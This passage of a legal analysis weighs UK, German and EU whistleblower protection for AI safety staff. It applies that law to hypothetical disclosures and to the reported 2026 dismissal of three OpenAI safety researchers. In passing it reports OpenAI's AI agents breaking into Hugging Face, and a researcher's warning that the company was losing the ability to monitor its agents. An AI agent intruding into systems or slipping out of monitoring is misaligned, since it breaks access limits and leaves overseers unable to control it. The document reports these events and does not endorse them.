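Her employer can dismiss her without breaching Part IVA, and she risks up to two years in prison. The government could also sue her for breach of confidence. She could defend that claim on public interest grounds, but a judge is unlikely to favour a disclosure that Parliament has made a crime.

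The weakest point in the prosecution's case is damage. Showing four pages to an MP who reads them and hands them back does less harm than publishing them in a newspaper, although the prosecution can rely on the type of document to show damage. The employee could apply for interim relief within seven days or bring a claim within six months, but she would have to persuade the tribunal that she had committed no offence. English law sets no time limit for prosecuting this offence.

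Suppose instead that her firm wrote the test itself, so it contains no agency material, and that she leaves out the attack prompts. The results would probably fall outside every category in the 1989 Act. MPs may receive disclosures about health and safety matters, such as the danger to patients, so Part IVA should protect her. She would also have a good public interest defence to a lawsuit.

### The four outcomes

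| Case | Lawsuit over the disclosure | Dismissal | Prosecution | Effect of the changed fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Paris to the AI Office** | She should win | Unlawful | Very unlikely | Attaching the weights exposes her to a lawsuit and dismissal over them |
| **2. London to the AI Office and AISI** | She should win, though the court weighs the interests | Probably unlawful | Unlikely | Not telling her employer may cost her protection from dismissal |
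| **3. Berlin to a newspaper** | She probably wins the trade-secret claim | Uncertain | Unlikely | A grievance probably loses the dismissal case and adds some risk of prosecution |
| **4. AISI evaluator to an MP** | She probably loses | Part IVA does not protect her | A serious risk | Without agency material, she probably wins on all three |

### The OpenAI dismissals

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to the first reports, which Common Dreams summarised. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate how its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

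OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company also said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not say what else the breach involved.

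The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Their fullest account is in a Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni had written a proposal that AI companies should not build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. He says he removed company secrets from it and had permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt is a researcher at another safety organisation, and METR later hired him to help examine the agents' logs. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. Both say the company also cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved the app, but that using it was not the only reason they lost their jobs. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email, while OpenAI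 says the access itself was not the problem.

The researchers probably worked under American law, since OpenAI is based in San Francisco. If they had worked in Berlin or London, the first question would be what they were allowed to share. An employee who shares information with her employer's permission has not disclosed it unlawfully and needs no exception. But a company can approve a conversation without approving every subject or every app, and the terms of any permission are not public. Anthropic has since set clearer rules for its own staff. Hindustan Times reports that staff should share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures.

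If the researchers did go beyond their permission, the legal outcome would depend mostly on what they disclosed. An unpublished model design is almost certainly a trade secret, but a policy proposal with the secrets removed is not. Article 5(b) would cover a leaked design only if it revealed misconduct, and a plan to build a model that is harder to monitor may be a bad idea without being misconduct. The Whistleblower Directive would protect the researchers only if the disclosure concerned a breach of EU law. They would probably also have to meet its conditions for public disclosure, unless the outside organisation was acting as the company's own auditor. A UK tribunal would apply section 43G.

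A stronger claim might rest on what the researchers told OpenAI itself. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents. He said he believes OpenAI dismissed him because of those warnings. In Britain, they could be protected disclosures if they gave enough facts to show a likely danger to health or safety. In the EU, they would have to concern a breach in a covered area.

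The case would then depend on why OpenAI dismissed them. In Germany, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI once a researcher proved that he had made a covered report. In Britain, OpenAI could cite *Bolton School* and argue that it dismissed them for how they handled information. They could respond with *Jhuti* if they could show that someone had invented that reason to hide the real one. The most important evidence would be the investigation file and the Signal messages, though some of the messages may no longer exist.

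Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI after co-writing a paper in 2025, so neither had two years' service. Under the British rules in force that autumn, they could not have brought an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. They would have had to prove that they were dismissed for whistleblowing or for another reason that needs no minimum service.
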